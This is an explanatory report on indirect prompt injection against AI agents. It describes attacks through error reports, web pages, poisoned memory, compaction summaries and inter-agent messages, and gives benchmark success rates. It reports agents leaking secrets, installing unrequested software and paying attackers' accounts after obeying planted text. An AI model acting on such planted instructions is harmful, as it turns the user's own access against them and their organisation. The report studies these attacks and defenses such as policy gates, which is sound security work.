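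But Sentry also controls what its MCP server sends to agents, and it could label which parts of a response came from an outside sender and which came from Sentry. Such labels would not reliably stop a model from following instructions in the text, but the software around the model could check them before running a command. Sentry's objection explains why it cannot clean incoming reports, but not why it should pass them to agents unlabeled.

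Tenet attributes the weakness to how agents handle tool results, not to Sentry alone. Callahan reports that Tenet's free tool for Cursor and Claude Code requires a person to approve commands that originate in outside data. *Agentjacking* reports that the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry body, sees the same exposure in customer support queues, code review platforms and services that collect logs. People outside the company can add text to each of these, and an agent may later read that text as guidance.

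Tenet followed up with an attack it calls "Ghostjacking", in which a company's own agents reroute its email and web traffic around its firewall. Infosecurity Magazine's *“Ghostjacking” Exploits AI Agents’ Trusted Access to Evade Firewall Controls* reports Tenet's claim that half of the Fortune 500 are vulnerable. As with the 2,388 exposed keys, this does not mean that an attack has happened. According to the article, an attacker could also leave backdoors in an agent's memory and settings, so the effects can continue after the agent first reads the attacker's text.

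### What has happened outside laboratories

Evidence of real-world attacks is strongest for planted text, weaker for agents acting on it, and weakest for resulting harm. Planted text is the easiest to find because much of it is on public web pages. In April 2026, Google and Forcepoint published the results of separate searches for it within a week of each other. Google used a store of 2 to 3 billion crawled pages per month, according to Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild*. Its researchers focused on static sites such as blogs and forums, including comment sections, and left out social media.

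People outside research laboratories are planting instructions aimed at AI agents in web pages. Forcepoint's researchers described ten examples from live websites. Their aims included financial fraud, destruction of data and theft of API keys, which are credentials for online services, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. *Fooling AI Agents*, from Unit 42, the research group of the security company Palo Alto Networks, also reports such instructions on the web.

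Ten examples cannot show how common the attack is. Forcepoint's system flagged pages that contained telltale phrases, so it would miss instructions worded differently. Such a search can also pick up pages that only discuss the attack, which someone then has to sort out by hand.

Finding an instruction planted in a web page does not show that any agent obeyed it. Whether an agent carries out the instruction depends on the model and the tools available. In *10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild*, Sewani writes for Forcepoint as though an agent that reads such a page will carry out its instructions. But he told Infosecurity Magazine that a browser agent that can only summarize is low-risk, and that the impact grows with the agent's privileges.

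The best evidence that agents in real use act on planted text comes from researchers who tested other people's systems. Tenet's package ran at outside companies, and Meged obtained secrets from a pipeline that Anthropic used. Neither attacker meant harm. CPO Magazine's *Over 100 AI Coding Agents Taken Over Via New “Agentjacking” Attack* says that Tenet's testing compromised several Fortune 500 companies. That wording is defensible in the sense that an outsider's code ran on the companies' machines, but readers could easily mistake it for a report of a crime.

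An incident involving Cline, an open-source coding assistant, comes closer to confirmed harm. According to an account on the website Beatmask, an attacker used stolen credentials to release a fake update. The update contained plain-language instructions that invoked developers' own AI assistants with the broadest permissions available. The assistants then installed OpenClaw, another agent, which could read the whole disk and run commands. The update stayed online for about eight hours, and people or automated systems downloaded it roughly 4,000 times.

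If Beatmask's account is right, developers' machines ran a powerful program that their owners had not asked for. That is a trust-boundary failure under the working definition, even if the attacker stole nothing. The number of downloads does not measure how many machines ran OpenClaw, because one machine can download a package repeatedly and some downloads never lead to an installation.

The shortage of confirmed cases is only weak evidence that attacks are rare. When an agent runs a command from a developer's account, the computer may record it as the developer's own action. An investigator who finds the command would still need to know what the agent had read before running it and who wrote that text.

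## How text loses its origin in memory, summaries and other agents

Just after an agent reads a web page, its context holds a partial record of where the text came from. The harness has marked the text as a tool result, and the tool call before it contains the page's address. But when the agent saves the text, summarizes it or passes it to another agent, it can keep the content and lose this record.

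Suppose a company uses agents to pay its suppliers, and a stranger publishes a web page stating that one supplier has a new bank account. The page contains no instructions, but its claim can come to look like the company's own knowledge if it passes through an agent's long-term memory, a summary of a long conversation or a report from another agent.

### Saved to memory and read back

Text from one session can affect a later one only through storage that outlasts the first session. *What If Prompt Injection Never Left?* (2026) gives agent memories, workspace files and databases as examples. The stored text has no effect until the system reads it back into the context.

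*Memory poisoning* means planting text that an agent saves and later acts on. *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) describes four ways an agent writes to its memory. The agent may follow an explicit request to remember something, even when the request appears in a document rather than the user's message. Its system prompt may tell it to save whatever seems useful. The harness may condense a session into memory when the context fills up or the session ends. Some agents also save a finished task as a reusable procedure for similar tasks.

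In the supplier example, the agent reads the stranger's page on Monday and saves a note with the new account number. The page's address is in the context then, but the note contains only the supplier's name and the number. On Friday, the user asks a new session to pay an invoice, and the harness puts the note into the context beside the request, where it looks to the model like a fact from the company's files.

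Text in an instruction file can gain even more authority. *LLM Agent Authorization Across Context Compaction* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Code loads a project file, CLAUDE.md, as part of a user message in each new session. The agent can also edit this file. If it copies a line from a web page into the file, that line appears in later sessions where the user's own words belong.

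Memory software can also make a claim sound more certain. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, gave two memory products, mem0 and LangMem, tentative remarks that a colleague had become an administrator. Both products rewrote every remark as a flat statement that she had administrator rights. With mem0, an agent handling access requests then granted everything those rights would cover. A simpler store that kept the original wording preserved the uncertainty. The tests used only ten planted remarks, so they show how the change happens but not how often in practice.

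In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) measured the loss of origin on a larger scale by building 350 pairs of conversation histories. Both histories in a pair contained the same claim, but in one the user stated it and in the other it came from a source that could not authorize the later action, such as a third party's report. The researchers tested seven ways of writing memories with each of seven 2026 models. In 48 of the 49 combinations, some unauthorized claims became memories that implied more authority than their source had, and the other combination saved none of these claims.

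This happened to 17.8% of the unauthorized claims on average. The models omitted 74.0% and kept only 8.2% with their status intact, so most of the safety came from leaving claims out. When the researchers gave agents a memory without its source, the agents took the forbidden action in 50.3% of cases and the equivalent permitted action in 49.4%, so they could not tell the two apart. Naming the source in the memory's text reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5%. Separate labels that survive the rewriting worked much better.

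### How often poisoned memory changes a later session

Dash and colleagues tested the whole path from planted text to later behavior on two agents, OpenClaw and Hermes, both running the model GPT-OSS-120B. Their attacker could plant text in web pages, emails, documents and tool results. The attacker could not read or edit the agent's memory, change its system prompt or pose as the user, and did not know which model the agent used.

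In each of 3,240 test cases, the agent did a task that involved planted text. Another model then searched the agent's memory for the attacker's instruction or a paraphrase of it. Finally, the agent answered a related question in a separate session, which tested whether its response reflected the instruction.

The study's "attack success rate" measures only how often the agent saved the instruction. It averaged 34.25% for OpenClaw and 66.67% for Hermes. Among the saved instructions, 17.40% influenced the later session on OpenClaw and 64.70% on Hermes. Multiplying the two rates for each type of attack and averaging the results gives an end-to-end success rate of about 5% for OpenClaw and 43% for Hermes.

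Dash and colleagues attribute the gap to how the agents handle memory. Hermes saves more freely and loads its memory automatically at the start of a session, while OpenClaw has to call a search tool. Free saving and automatic loading help an agent with long projects, so restricting them makes memory less useful.

The study used only one model. In its email, Slack and web-browsing tests, the researchers supplied the text in a labeled block and told the agent to treat it as untrusted, rather than delivering it through a real tool call. This makes the tests less realistic, but it also means these agents had a record of the text's origin and a warning about it when they decided what to save.

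The researchers also tried four defenses built to detect ordinary prompt injection. The best one caught 67.67% of the attacks and raised false alarms on 1% of harmless inputs. It caught only 42.5% of the attacks that read like normal information. The false account number belongs to this group because it contains no command for a detector to find.

### Compressed into a summary

Text can also lose its origin within one session. When a conversation approaches the model's context limit, the harness has a model summarize the earlier turns and continues from the summary, a step called *compaction*. This replaces many separate messages, each marked as coming from the user, the model or a tool, with one block of text that has a single mark.

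Fei and colleagues recorded 100 automatic compactions in Claude Code and 1,008 in OpenAI's Codex, running Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol. In all 1,108, the harness inserted the summary as a *user* message. Any third-party text that remained in the summary therefore had the same role label as the user's request.

The mistake can disable a defense that relies on the user's request. The researchers tested Progent, a system in which a model reads the latest user message and writes a policy listing the tools and argument values the agent may use. Progent then blocks any call outside the policy. Progent normally writes one policy per session, but the researchers had it write a new one for each request. The agent then completed a second task in 41 of 60 sessions, compared with 7 of 60 under a fixed policy.

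The attacker in this study could write to material the agent reads and to files the harness later loads. The attacker knew how the defense worked but could not change the code, the models or the user's messages. The main tests used GPT-4o mini as the agent and summarizer and GPT-4o to write the policies. The tasks came from AgentDojo, a benchmark of simulated office and banking work.

The new policy named the attacker's account in 16 of 30 banking cases when the summary appeared as a user message, and in none of 28 when the same summary appeared as a tool result. Across 100 attacked tasks, the attacker's action succeeded 31 times after compaction with Progent running and 33 times with no defense.

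Newer models handled planted instructions much better. GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5.5 flagged the attacker's account or address as suspicious in 219 of the 220 summaries that kept it, but they rarely flagged false data. In one test, the user gave the agent a landlord's account number and asked what a notice said. The notice, which came from the attacker, gave a different account number. After compaction, the user asked the agent to pay the rent. When GPT-4o wrote the policy from the summary, the policy allowed payment to the attacker's account in 91% of cases, compared with 59% when GPT-5.5 wrote it. A policy written from the user's own messages never allowed the payment. An agent running on GPT-5.4 mini under the policies from the summaries paid the attacker in 33 of 80 episodes.

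A better summarizer cannot fully solve this problem. Let *p*<sub>L</sub> be the probability that a check allows an action using a value from a legitimate record, and *p*<sub>A</sub> the probability when the attacker wrote the record. Fei and colleagues prove that any check that sees only text satisfies

*p*<sub>L</sub> − *p*<sub>A</sub> ≤ TV(*P*<sub>L</sub>, *P*<sub>A</sub>).

*P*<sub>L</sub> and *P*<sub>A</sub> are the probability distributions of everything the check reads in the two cases. TV is their total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to any set of texts. If forged notices look exactly like genuine ones, the distance is zero, and the check must allow both equally often. It can tell them apart only with information about who wrote the text.

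The researchers' remedy preserves that information for the user's messages. The harness attaches a cryptographic tag to each message when it arrives. After compaction, the model that writes the policy receives only the tagged messages, complete and in order, while the agent still works from the summary. In 40 attacked tasks, the attacker succeeded seven times without this gate and never with it.

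The gate adds less than half a millisecond per request. When the summary appeared as a tool result, the agent completed 19 of the 40 tasks with the gate and 18 without it. It completed 27 when there was no compaction, so the summary seems to have reduced task completion more than the gate did. The tests replayed benchmark sessions, and nobody has reported results from a production system. The gate also cannot help when the user tells the agent to pay whatever account the notice gives, because it does not establish who wrote the notice.

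OpenAI has made a simpler change. Since 15 October 2026, the reviewer that checks Codex's actions has treated compaction summaries as the assistant's words instead of the user's.

### Passed from one agent to another

Companies often divide work among agents with different rights. Suppose the company in the supplier example has a research agent that can browse the web, a validating agent that reviews proposed payments and an executing agent that can send money.

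The research agent finds the stranger's page and reports the account number on it as the supplier's new one. The page's URL is in its context, but it leaves the URL out of its report. The validating agent receives a plausible answer from the agent assigned to find it, confirms that the supplier and amount match the user's request, and approves the payment. The executing agent sends the money to the stranger because the approval came from the agent responsible for approvals and the user did ask to pay the invoice.

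Each receiver had good reason to trust the sender, but nobody checked the sentence against an independent source. A stranger who could influence only a browsing tool directed a payment, which made the executing agent a confused deputy. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) notes that an attacker does not need access to the channels between agents, since the first agent relays the text through its normal interface. Extra reviewers may add little protection. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) warns that approving agents may treat an earlier agent's confidence score as independent confirmation.

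An agent can also pass on a request it has no right to carry out itself. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (2026) describes how planted web text can lead a search agent to ask a smart-lock agent to open the front door. Fei and colleagues observed that the harness in Claude Code delivers a parent agent's instructions to a sub-agent as a user message.

In *The Dark Side of LLMs* (2025), every model tested ran a harmful command when a peer agent requested it. Those models are now old, and the reviewer in a later experiment was much less trusting.

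### The four-agent experiment

In *Trust propagation and structural containment in Multi-agent LLM pipelines*, Safin, Zisad and colleagues (2026) built a system with a Supervisor, a Researcher, a Validator and an Executor. The Supervisor followed fixed rules, and the Researcher and Validator used the model Gemma 4 31B. The Executor could change a database of 1,000 email records. The team ran 36 safe and 24 unsafe tasks three times under each main condition.

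In one attack, the Researcher retrieved a document containing a forged approval, with a confidence score and a claim about its source. The Validator received the Researcher's summary but no record of where the information came from. It approved none of the unsafe tasks, even with the other protections switched off. But the forged approval also led it to block 59.3% of the safe tasks without those protections and 49.1% with them, so an attacker could still stop much of the legitimate work.

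The other attack assumed a stronger attacker. The researchers replaced the Validator with a routine that forged approvals and had the secret key to sign them. They call this "memory poisoning", but the attack did not require any model to store or accept false information. When the Executor had no further protection, all the unsafe actions ran. This 100% rate follows from the set-up, so it does not measure how easily a model can be fooled.

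The experiment is more informative about containment. The researchers added a signed token for each approval and a separate policy check before execution, which together stopped every unsafe action. In one further run of the 60 tasks, the policy check alone also stopped every unsafe action, but the token alone stopped none because the attacker had the signing key. A hand-written policy that did not use the experiment's answer labels worked equally well, though the same group wrote both the policy and the tasks.

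To block fewer safe tasks, Safin and colleagues put another model call, the Observer, between the Researcher and the Validator. It removed claims that someone had already approved a task. The share of safe tasks blocked fell from 49.1% to 7.4%, but the Validator now approved 4.2% of the unsafe ones, which the policy check then stopped. The Observer adds one model call per task, and the researchers caution that their forged approvals were conspicuous.

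The supplier's false account number would be harder to contain. The hand-written policy checked the type of action and the resources it could touch. A similar policy that allows payments to suppliers would also allow a payment to the false account, unless the policy included the correct account number.

### Why checks on a single session miss the attack

When memory carries the false account number from Monday to Friday, neither session looks like an attack. On Monday, the agent reads a page and saves a note but makes no payment. On Friday, it reads its memory and pays an invoice at the user's request, without opening any outside material. A monitor that checks only Friday's session finds a legitimate request and an account that appears to be known. To connect the payment to the page, the monitor would need Monday's record of where the note came from.

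Many security tests are limited to measuring success in the session where the agent reads the planted text. *MemoryDojo* (Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues, 2026) instead counts only what happens in later sessions. In one example, an email falsely claims that the user wants invoices forwarded to a certain address. An agent without memory might leak one invoice, but an agent that saves the claim as a preference might leak every future one.

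Their benchmark plants text once in a tool result and follows the agent through up to 60 sessions. All five memory systems they tested were vulnerable, to very different degrees. The text can also spread after it enters memory. An agent that acts on a poisoned note may save a record of what it did, and a later session may retrieve that record. Deleting the original note would then leave the record in place, and although it accurately describes what the agent did, it still contains the attacker's information.

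*MemPoison* (2026) reports that checking each entry as the agent saves it is much less effective against attacks more complex than direct corruption of memory. However, an agent may not follow a planted rule it has saved, as *MemHarmBench* (2026) notes. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (2026) also cautions that an earlier claim of more than 95% success in planting memories came largely from idealized settings.

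A check on Friday's payment can still work if it uses information from outside the agent's memory. Kwon gave access-control agents a reliable staff directory to compare with a poisoned memory. The three models tested then granted no wrong requests and still approved the legitimate ones. The company could likewise compare the account number with its own supplier register, as long as the agent cannot update the register from a web page.

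## Why the model acts on text it was only asked to read

A reliable supplier register protects against a false account number, but many of the attacks described earlier planted commands instead of facts. LayerX's calendar entry described a task, and Tenet's error report recommended running a program. The users wanted their agents to read this material, but the agents also did what it said. This happened partly because of how a language model receives text, and partly because people want agents to follow much of what they read.

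### One sequence of tokens

A harness stores a conversation as separate messages, each with a role such as system, user or tool. Before each step, software joins the messages into one text, splits it into *tokens* (words or pieces of words, represented as numbers), and gives the model the whole sequence. Special tokens mark where each message begins and its role, but they are part of the same sequence as the text.

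From the sequence so far, *x*₁ to *x*<sub>t</sub>, the model computes a probability for every possible next token:

*P*(*x*<sub>t+1</sub> | *x*₁, …, *x*<sub>t</sub>).

The software picks a token according to these probabilities, adds it to the end and repeats the calculation. The model produces a tool call in the same way, from the tool's name to the last argument. The user's request and a stranger's sentence are both among the *x*'s, so either can change the call.

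A well-built harness prevents outside text from producing genuine role markers, so the model can detect where a tool result starts and ends. But nothing in the model's computation forces it to treat the tokens inside that result only as data. David C makes this point when he warns against comparing prompt injection with SQL injection, because a database can receive commands and data separately.

How the model responds to a tool result depends on its training. Developers train it on many examples in which the right response is to carry out the user's request and ignore commands in the material. This makes the right response more likely but doesn't guarantee it, and it may be less likely when the text is unlike anything in the training examples. By contrast, an operating system enforces file permissions by comparing an account with a list, so the wording of a request doesn't affect the result.

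Because the software usually picks tokens with some randomness, the same planted text can also fail once and work the next time.

### Content that the agent has to follow

Even if training could make a model ignore every instruction outside the user's own message, the resulting agent would be of little use. If a user asks it to order the ingredients for a recipe on a website, the recipe has to determine what it buys. If a developer asks it to set up a downloaded project, it has to run the commands in the project's build guide. If it is told to "fix this ticket", it has to read the ticket to learn what to do, and a customer may have written that request.

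An agent can still be attacked when the user decides *what* it does and the content decides only *how*. In the build guide example, installing packages is part of how to set up the project, so an attacker who can add a line to the guide can get the agent to install a package of the attacker's choice. The developer wanted the agent to follow the guide and would have objected to that line, but it is a command in the same file as all the others. Tenet's false error report exploited the same weakness.

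A careful engineer would ask whether the project needs the package and who last changed the guide. A model can also consider these questions, and better models probably do so more often, but the text may not contain the answers. Fei and colleagues proved that a check based only on text cannot distinguish a forged record from a genuine one that looks the same, and the model also receives only text.

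### Crude requests and requests that fit the task

Researchers have spent several years measuring how often agents follow planted text. AgentDojo (2024), which Fei and colleagues used to test Progent, was an early benchmark for this, but its original results are for models that developers have since replaced.

*Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (Mellafe Zuvic, 2026) summarizes a newer benchmark as background to its audit of agent frameworks. The benchmark compares two ways of asking for the same dangerous action. The crude version simply asks for it, while the *task-aligned* version presents it as necessary to complete the user's task. The table gives the share of test cases in which each model attempted the action.

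| Model | Crude request | Task-aligned request |
|---|---|---|
| glm-4.7 | 28.3% | 100% |
| gemma-3-12b-it | 0% | 57.1% |
| mistral-large | 2.7% | 45.9% |
| Latam-GPT, in English | 32.0% | 52.0% |
| Latam-GPT, in Spanish | 24.0% | 4.0% |

For the first three models, the increase is far too large to be chance. Gemma never followed a crude request, so it would have looked perfectly safe in a test with only crude requests. The increase fits the explanation above, because a task-aligned request resembles the legitimate steps that the model learns to carry out in training.

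Latam-GPT, a model adapted for Latin America, fits the pattern less well. Its increase in English could be due to chance, and in Spanish the task-aligned requests worked less often. Mellafe Zuvic ran a compressed copy of the model with its normal tool-calling format switched off, so the model may have failed to produce some calls for reasons other than caution.

A separate part of the benchmark tested 27 models on task-aligned requests. The mean attempt rate was 60.3% for 12 cheaper models and 18.9% for 15 flagship models, but both groups included models with high rates. Individual rates ranged from 0% for gemini-3.1-pro-preview to 100% for gpt-4o-mini.

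These numbers count attempts. A test succeeds when the model issues an unauthorized tool call or reproduces a unique string used as evidence of a leak. The tools ran in a sandbox that blocked real consequences, so none of the attempts would count as a trust-boundary failure under the working definition. An attempt still matters because the harness would have executed the call in an agent with no further check.

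The gap between the two groups is less certain than it appears from the averages. A single author designed the benchmark and sorted the models by whether their cost suits high-volume work, without knowing which models companies use. He reports the group means without paired confidence intervals, which would show how much the difference might change with other test cases. The cheaper group also includes at least one model from 2024, so age may explain some of the difference.

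Other tests give mixed evidence on whether cheaper models are easier to mislead. In OpenAI's tests of its GPT-5.6 family, planted instructions succeeded 3.77% of the time against Sol, the most capable version, and 2.94% against Luna, according to TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks*. But an outside benchmark put the other GPT-5.6 models behind Sol. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s new budget model gets much better at ignoring hidden commands* (2026) reports similarly mixed results for Claude Haiku 5.5, a cheap model. Haiku largely matched Anthropic's frontier models against attackers who adapted their attempts, but it did worse than Sonnet 5.5 and Opus 5.5 on the outside benchmark, mostly in tasks where it operated a graphical interface. A low price therefore doesn't prove that a model is easily misled, though a company that switches to a cheaper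 one should repeat its tests.

### Marking, training and detection

Developers have tried several ways to strengthen the model's preference for its user. The simplest is to mark untrusted text more clearly than the ordinary role markers do. PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots* describes Microsoft's use of a technique called spotlighting to set untrusted input apart from the rest of the prompt.

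Extra marks are especially useful when the role marker is misleading. If a user pastes a stranger's email into a chat, the harness labels the whole message as the user's because the user sent it, even though the stranger wrote the email. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Opus 5.5* lists pasted text among the things developers may need to handle differently than with Opus 5, and it advises them to mark the text if the model follows instructions inside it.

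Marks are easy to add and don't require a new model. However, the model receives them as more tokens, so their effect depends on how well it has learned to follow them. In the memory tests by Zhan and colleagues, stating a claim's source in the text reduced forbidden actions only modestly.

OpenAI trains its models to follow an *instruction hierarchy*, a ranking of authority in which text from tools has no authority of its own. It also trains them against GPT-Red, an automated attacker that searches for inputs that make the model disobey. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that this training is meant to strengthen resistance while preserving the model's ability to complete legitimate tasks. If training rewarded only resistance, a model could score perfectly by refusing to follow any build guide.

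The card reports a success rate of 99.99% in tests where a *user* tries to override the system's or developer's instructions. Against instructions planted in outside content, the rate rose from 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 99.79% for Astra, which means the failure rate fell to about one eighteenth of its earlier level. GPT-Red supplied attacks for both the training and these tests, so Astra may do worse against attackers who use different methods.

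In another OpenAI test, an agent with a browsing task could reach a simulated message board that nobody had asked it to read. Posts there encouraged it to disclose private information or approve improper access. Sol used the board in 84% of runs and followed the posts' instructions in 52%. Astra used it in 27% and followed none. OpenAI repeatedly revised this test to provoke bad behavior, so Sol's rate does not predict how often it would misbehave in ordinary use.

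Detectors are separate classifiers added without changing the model. Some read incoming text for signs of an attack, while others, called probes, examine the model's internal activity as it processes the text. When a detector flags an attack, the harness can block the content or stop the agent. Detection can help a great deal. VentureBeat reports that in Anthropic's tests of a browser agent running Claude Opus 4.8, attacks succeeded in 31.5% of attempts without the product's safeguards and 0.5% with them.

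A detector also learns from examples, so it can miss an attack that looks like ordinary material. A stricter detector will also block more legitimate build guides. The best detector that Dash and colleagues tested on memory attacks missed more than half of those that read like normal information.

All these kinds of defense tend to look best against a fixed set of old attacks, but a real attacker can study a defense and adapt to it. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) found that stronger, adaptive attacks bypass defenses against prompt injection. A low attack success rate therefore means little without a description of the attacker, and the best tests now let the attacker adapt.

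### What current tests report

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, published on 22 September, reports that the model performed similarly to or better than Opus 5 on every prompt injection test in the card. It also warns that Opus 5.5 is more likely than previous models to follow some malicious instructions. Developers therefore shouldn't assume that the new model is safer in every situation.

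In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, Bruce Schneier (2026) quotes Anthropic's results on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan. Attacks on Opus 5 succeeded 0.2% of the time on the first attempt and 2.0% of the time within 15 attempts. The rate within 15 attempts was 16.5% for Meta's Muse Spark, the best-performing model from another company, and 20.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

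OpenAI also had Gray Swan test Astra on a benchmark of 1,810 selected attacks on agents that wrote code, called tools or operated a computer. The estimated attack success rate within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% come from different reports, so they don't show that Astra is four times as vulnerable. Sol scored 20.0% in Anthropic's report and 27.0% in OpenAI's, so the two tests evidently differed in their attacks or settings. Models can be compared within each report. Both reports credit Gray Swan's benchmark, which is better evidence than a company's private test, although the model makers chose to publish the results.

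The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that no attack on Anthropic's browser agent succeeded across 129 scenarios. This is a great improvement on earlier browser agents, but 129 scenarios cannot rule out a small weakness. If attacks worked in about 2.3% of all possible scenarios, a random sample of 129 would still have a 5% chance of including none of them (0.977¹²⁹ ≈ 0.05). Attackers do not choose scenarios at random, so the actual risk depends on whether they can find the cases the test left out.

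How often an injection succeeds also depends heavily on the task. VentureBeat reports that all 200 injection attempts failed against Claude Opus 4.6 in a restricted coding environment. When the same model operated a graphical screen with extended thinking and no safeguards, the first attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. A single score for a model can hide this difference, so a company needs the figure for the kind of agent it plans to run.

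### Repeated attempts

A stranger who can send one email can usually send hundreds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, the probability of at least one success in *n* attempts is

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*n*</sup>.

PYMNTS describes a 1% attack success rate in Anthropic's tests against an adaptive attacker as a meaningful risk. The risk grows with repeated attempts. The probability that 200 attempts all fail is 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 13%, so the attacker has about an 87% chance of succeeding at least once.

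At Astra's average failure rate of 0.21%, the chance of at least one failure in 200 independent attempts would be 34%. To keep that chance below 5%, the rate per attempt would have to be under about 0.026%, or one in 3,900. Few teams run enough tests to measure a rate that low.

But real attempts are seldom independent. The last column of the table below applies the formula to the measured rate for a single attempt. The figures for Opus 4.5 come from The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*, and the others from VentureBeat and Schneier.

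| Model and test | One attempt | Attempts | Measured success | If independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 10 | 33.6% | 38% |
| Opus 4.5, Gray Swan | 4.7% | 100 | 63% | 99% |
| Opus 4.6, graphical screen, no safeguards | 17.8% | 200 | 78.6% | over 99.9% |
| Opus 4.8, Gray Swan | 0.5% | 15 | 5.5% | 7% |
| Opus 5, Gray Swan | 0.2% | 15 | 2.0% | 3% |

The measured rates are all lower than the formula predicts, and the gap is widest after many attempts, probably because scenarios differ in difficulty. If attacks succeed 2% of the time in half the scenarios and never in the other half, the average for one attempt is still 1%. After 200 attempts, the attacker has almost certainly succeeded in the vulnerable half, so the overall rate is about 49% instead of the 87% the formula predicts. Any such variation lowers the overall rate, because extra attempts make no difference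 in scenarios where an attack has already succeeded or never will.

Repeating the same text adds even less when the model's output has little randomness. Mellafe Zuvic set randomness to zero, so each model would respond nearly the same way every time. In his tests, a rate of 60% means that about 60% of the test cases worked, and a case that failed would probably fail again if resent.

Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. Someone who sees why one attempt failed can make the next more likely to succeed. This requires feedback, which a person attacking their own copy of an agent has in full and a stranger emailing a company often lacks. An attacker can also practice on a copy and send the victim only the version that worked. That single attempt is then far more likely to succeed than the average success rate in a table would suggest.

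If an attacker sends one message to 200 companies and each agent has a 1% chance of following it, the attack will succeed at two companies on average, whether or not the attempts are independent. But companies that use the same model with similar settings will tend to fail together, so most messages might work nowhere while an occasional one works at dozens of companies on the same day.

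## What stands between a proposed tool call and its execution

An attacker who keeps trying will sometimes get even a resistant model to propose a harmful call, but the harness can still refuse to run it. Suppose a shop uses an agent to manage its payments, and a stranger's email falsely says the shop has changed banks. The agent proposes a call to `update_payout_account` with an account number nobody at the shop recognizes. If the call runs, the shop's income goes to the stranger.

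A developer can apply five safeguards to a tool call. The harness can confirm that the tool exists and that the arguments are well formed. A policy can restrict the arguments' values, a person or another model can review the call, and a sandbox can limit what the tool reaches while it runs. Many agents check only the tool's name and the form of its arguments.

### Checking the tool and the form of its arguments

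*Capability gating* means deciding in advance which tools an agent may use at all. The harness looks up the proposed tool's name in a list and refuses the call if the name is missing. This check takes little compute and is dependable. If the payout tool is not on the list, the agent cannot use it to change the payout account, whatever instructions the email contains. But the shop wants its agent to handle genuine changes, so the tool has to be on the list, and gating then permits every use of it.

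The harness may then compare the arguments with the tool's schema. The schema might require an account string and a numeric amount, so a call with no account fails. A stranger's account number passes because it has the right form.

Neither check establishes whether the shop wants its money sent to this account. That requires *per-call authorization*, which means deciding whether to allow each tool call based on its actual argument values. Mellafe Zuvic looked for such a check in the public source code of three toolkits for building agents: LangChain (with its companion LangGraph) and LlamaIndex, which are general frameworks, and the Stripe Agent Toolkit, which connects agents to the payment company Stripe. All three gate capabilities by default, but none authorizes each call based on its argument values.

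LangChain and LangGraph find the tool by name, usually validate the form of the input, and run the tool. Developers can attach functions that observe the call, but cannot rely on them to block it. LlamaIndex checks that the named tool exists, then passes it the model's arguments. Stripe's toolkit adds a list of permitted actions and a restricted key, a credential that works only for certain operations. Within those limits, the toolkit forwards the amount, customer and other values the model supplied.

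To confirm the gap, Mellafe Zuvic gave LangChain a fixed tool call naming an unknown payout account in a simulated shop. LangChain changed the account, and LlamaIndex did the same in a companion test.

The audit covers particular versions and excludes any checks that Stripe's remote servers may make. Mellafe Zuvic does not call these defaults vulnerabilities, because the frameworks leave authorization to the developers who use them. That is reasonable, since a list of the accounts each shop trusts cannot be built into LangChain. But a developer who adds a payment tool and changes nothing else currently creates a confused deputy. LangChain could block payment tools until the developer supplies a policy.

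### ScopeGate, stage by stage

Mellafe Zuvic's remedy is ScopeGate, a program that sits between the model and the tools. It compares each proposed call with a policy written by the operator, and no language model takes part in the decision. The payout call goes through it as follows:

1. Scope: ScopeGate looks for the tool in the policy. The shop has listed `update_payout_account`, so the call continues. ScopeGate would deny an unlisted or misspelled tool here.
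2. Authorization: ScopeGate compares the account with the shop's list of verified accounts. The stranger's account is missing, so ScopeGate denies the call and the tool never runs.
3. Money ceiling: a call that pays or refunds money must name an amount *a* with 0 ≤ *a* ≤ *c*, where *c* is the operator's ceiling. The payout call has already failed, but a refund to a verified account would reach this stage.
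4. Idempotency: a call with side effects may need an idempotency key, a label for one intended operation that keeps a repeated request from paying twice. The key has to come from trusted software, and ScopeGate denies the call if it is missing.
5. Default deny: a call runs only if it has passed every stage. An error inside ScopeGate also counts as a denial.

ScopeGate denied all 48 calls in a prepared set of attempts to get around it, which included altered tool names, values of the wrong type and strange amounts. The set had exposed a bug in an earlier version, which accepted "not a number", a value used for undefined results, as an amount. Every comparison with that value is false, so a program that blocks only amounts greater than the ceiling lets it pass. ScopeGate now must confirm that the amount is within range before allowing a call.

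In another test, the model GLM-5.2 played an attacker who received the reason for each denial and tried again. Over 40 rounds, it produced 29 unauthorized calls, which ScopeGate denied, along with nine malformed attempts and two harmless calls. In simulated payment tasks, three models each proposed the unauthorized payout in all ten trials, and ScopeGate stopped every payout. ScopeGate also allowed all ten legitimate calls in a separate control test.

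A program that compares an account with a fixed list will always reject an unlisted account, so the attacks mostly test for programming errors. Ten legitimate calls are also too few to show much about everyday use. A control that wrongly blocked one legitimate call in four would still allow all ten about 6% of the time (0.75¹⁰ ≈ 0.06).

Like the supplier register described earlier, the list of verified accounts protects the shop only if the agent cannot change it. Mellafe Zuvic excludes every policy entry that comes from a model's output, even indirectly or before the conversation starts, so the shop could not, for example, have a model compile the list from old emails. The drawback is that when the shop really changes banks, someone has to update the list by another route before the agent can help.

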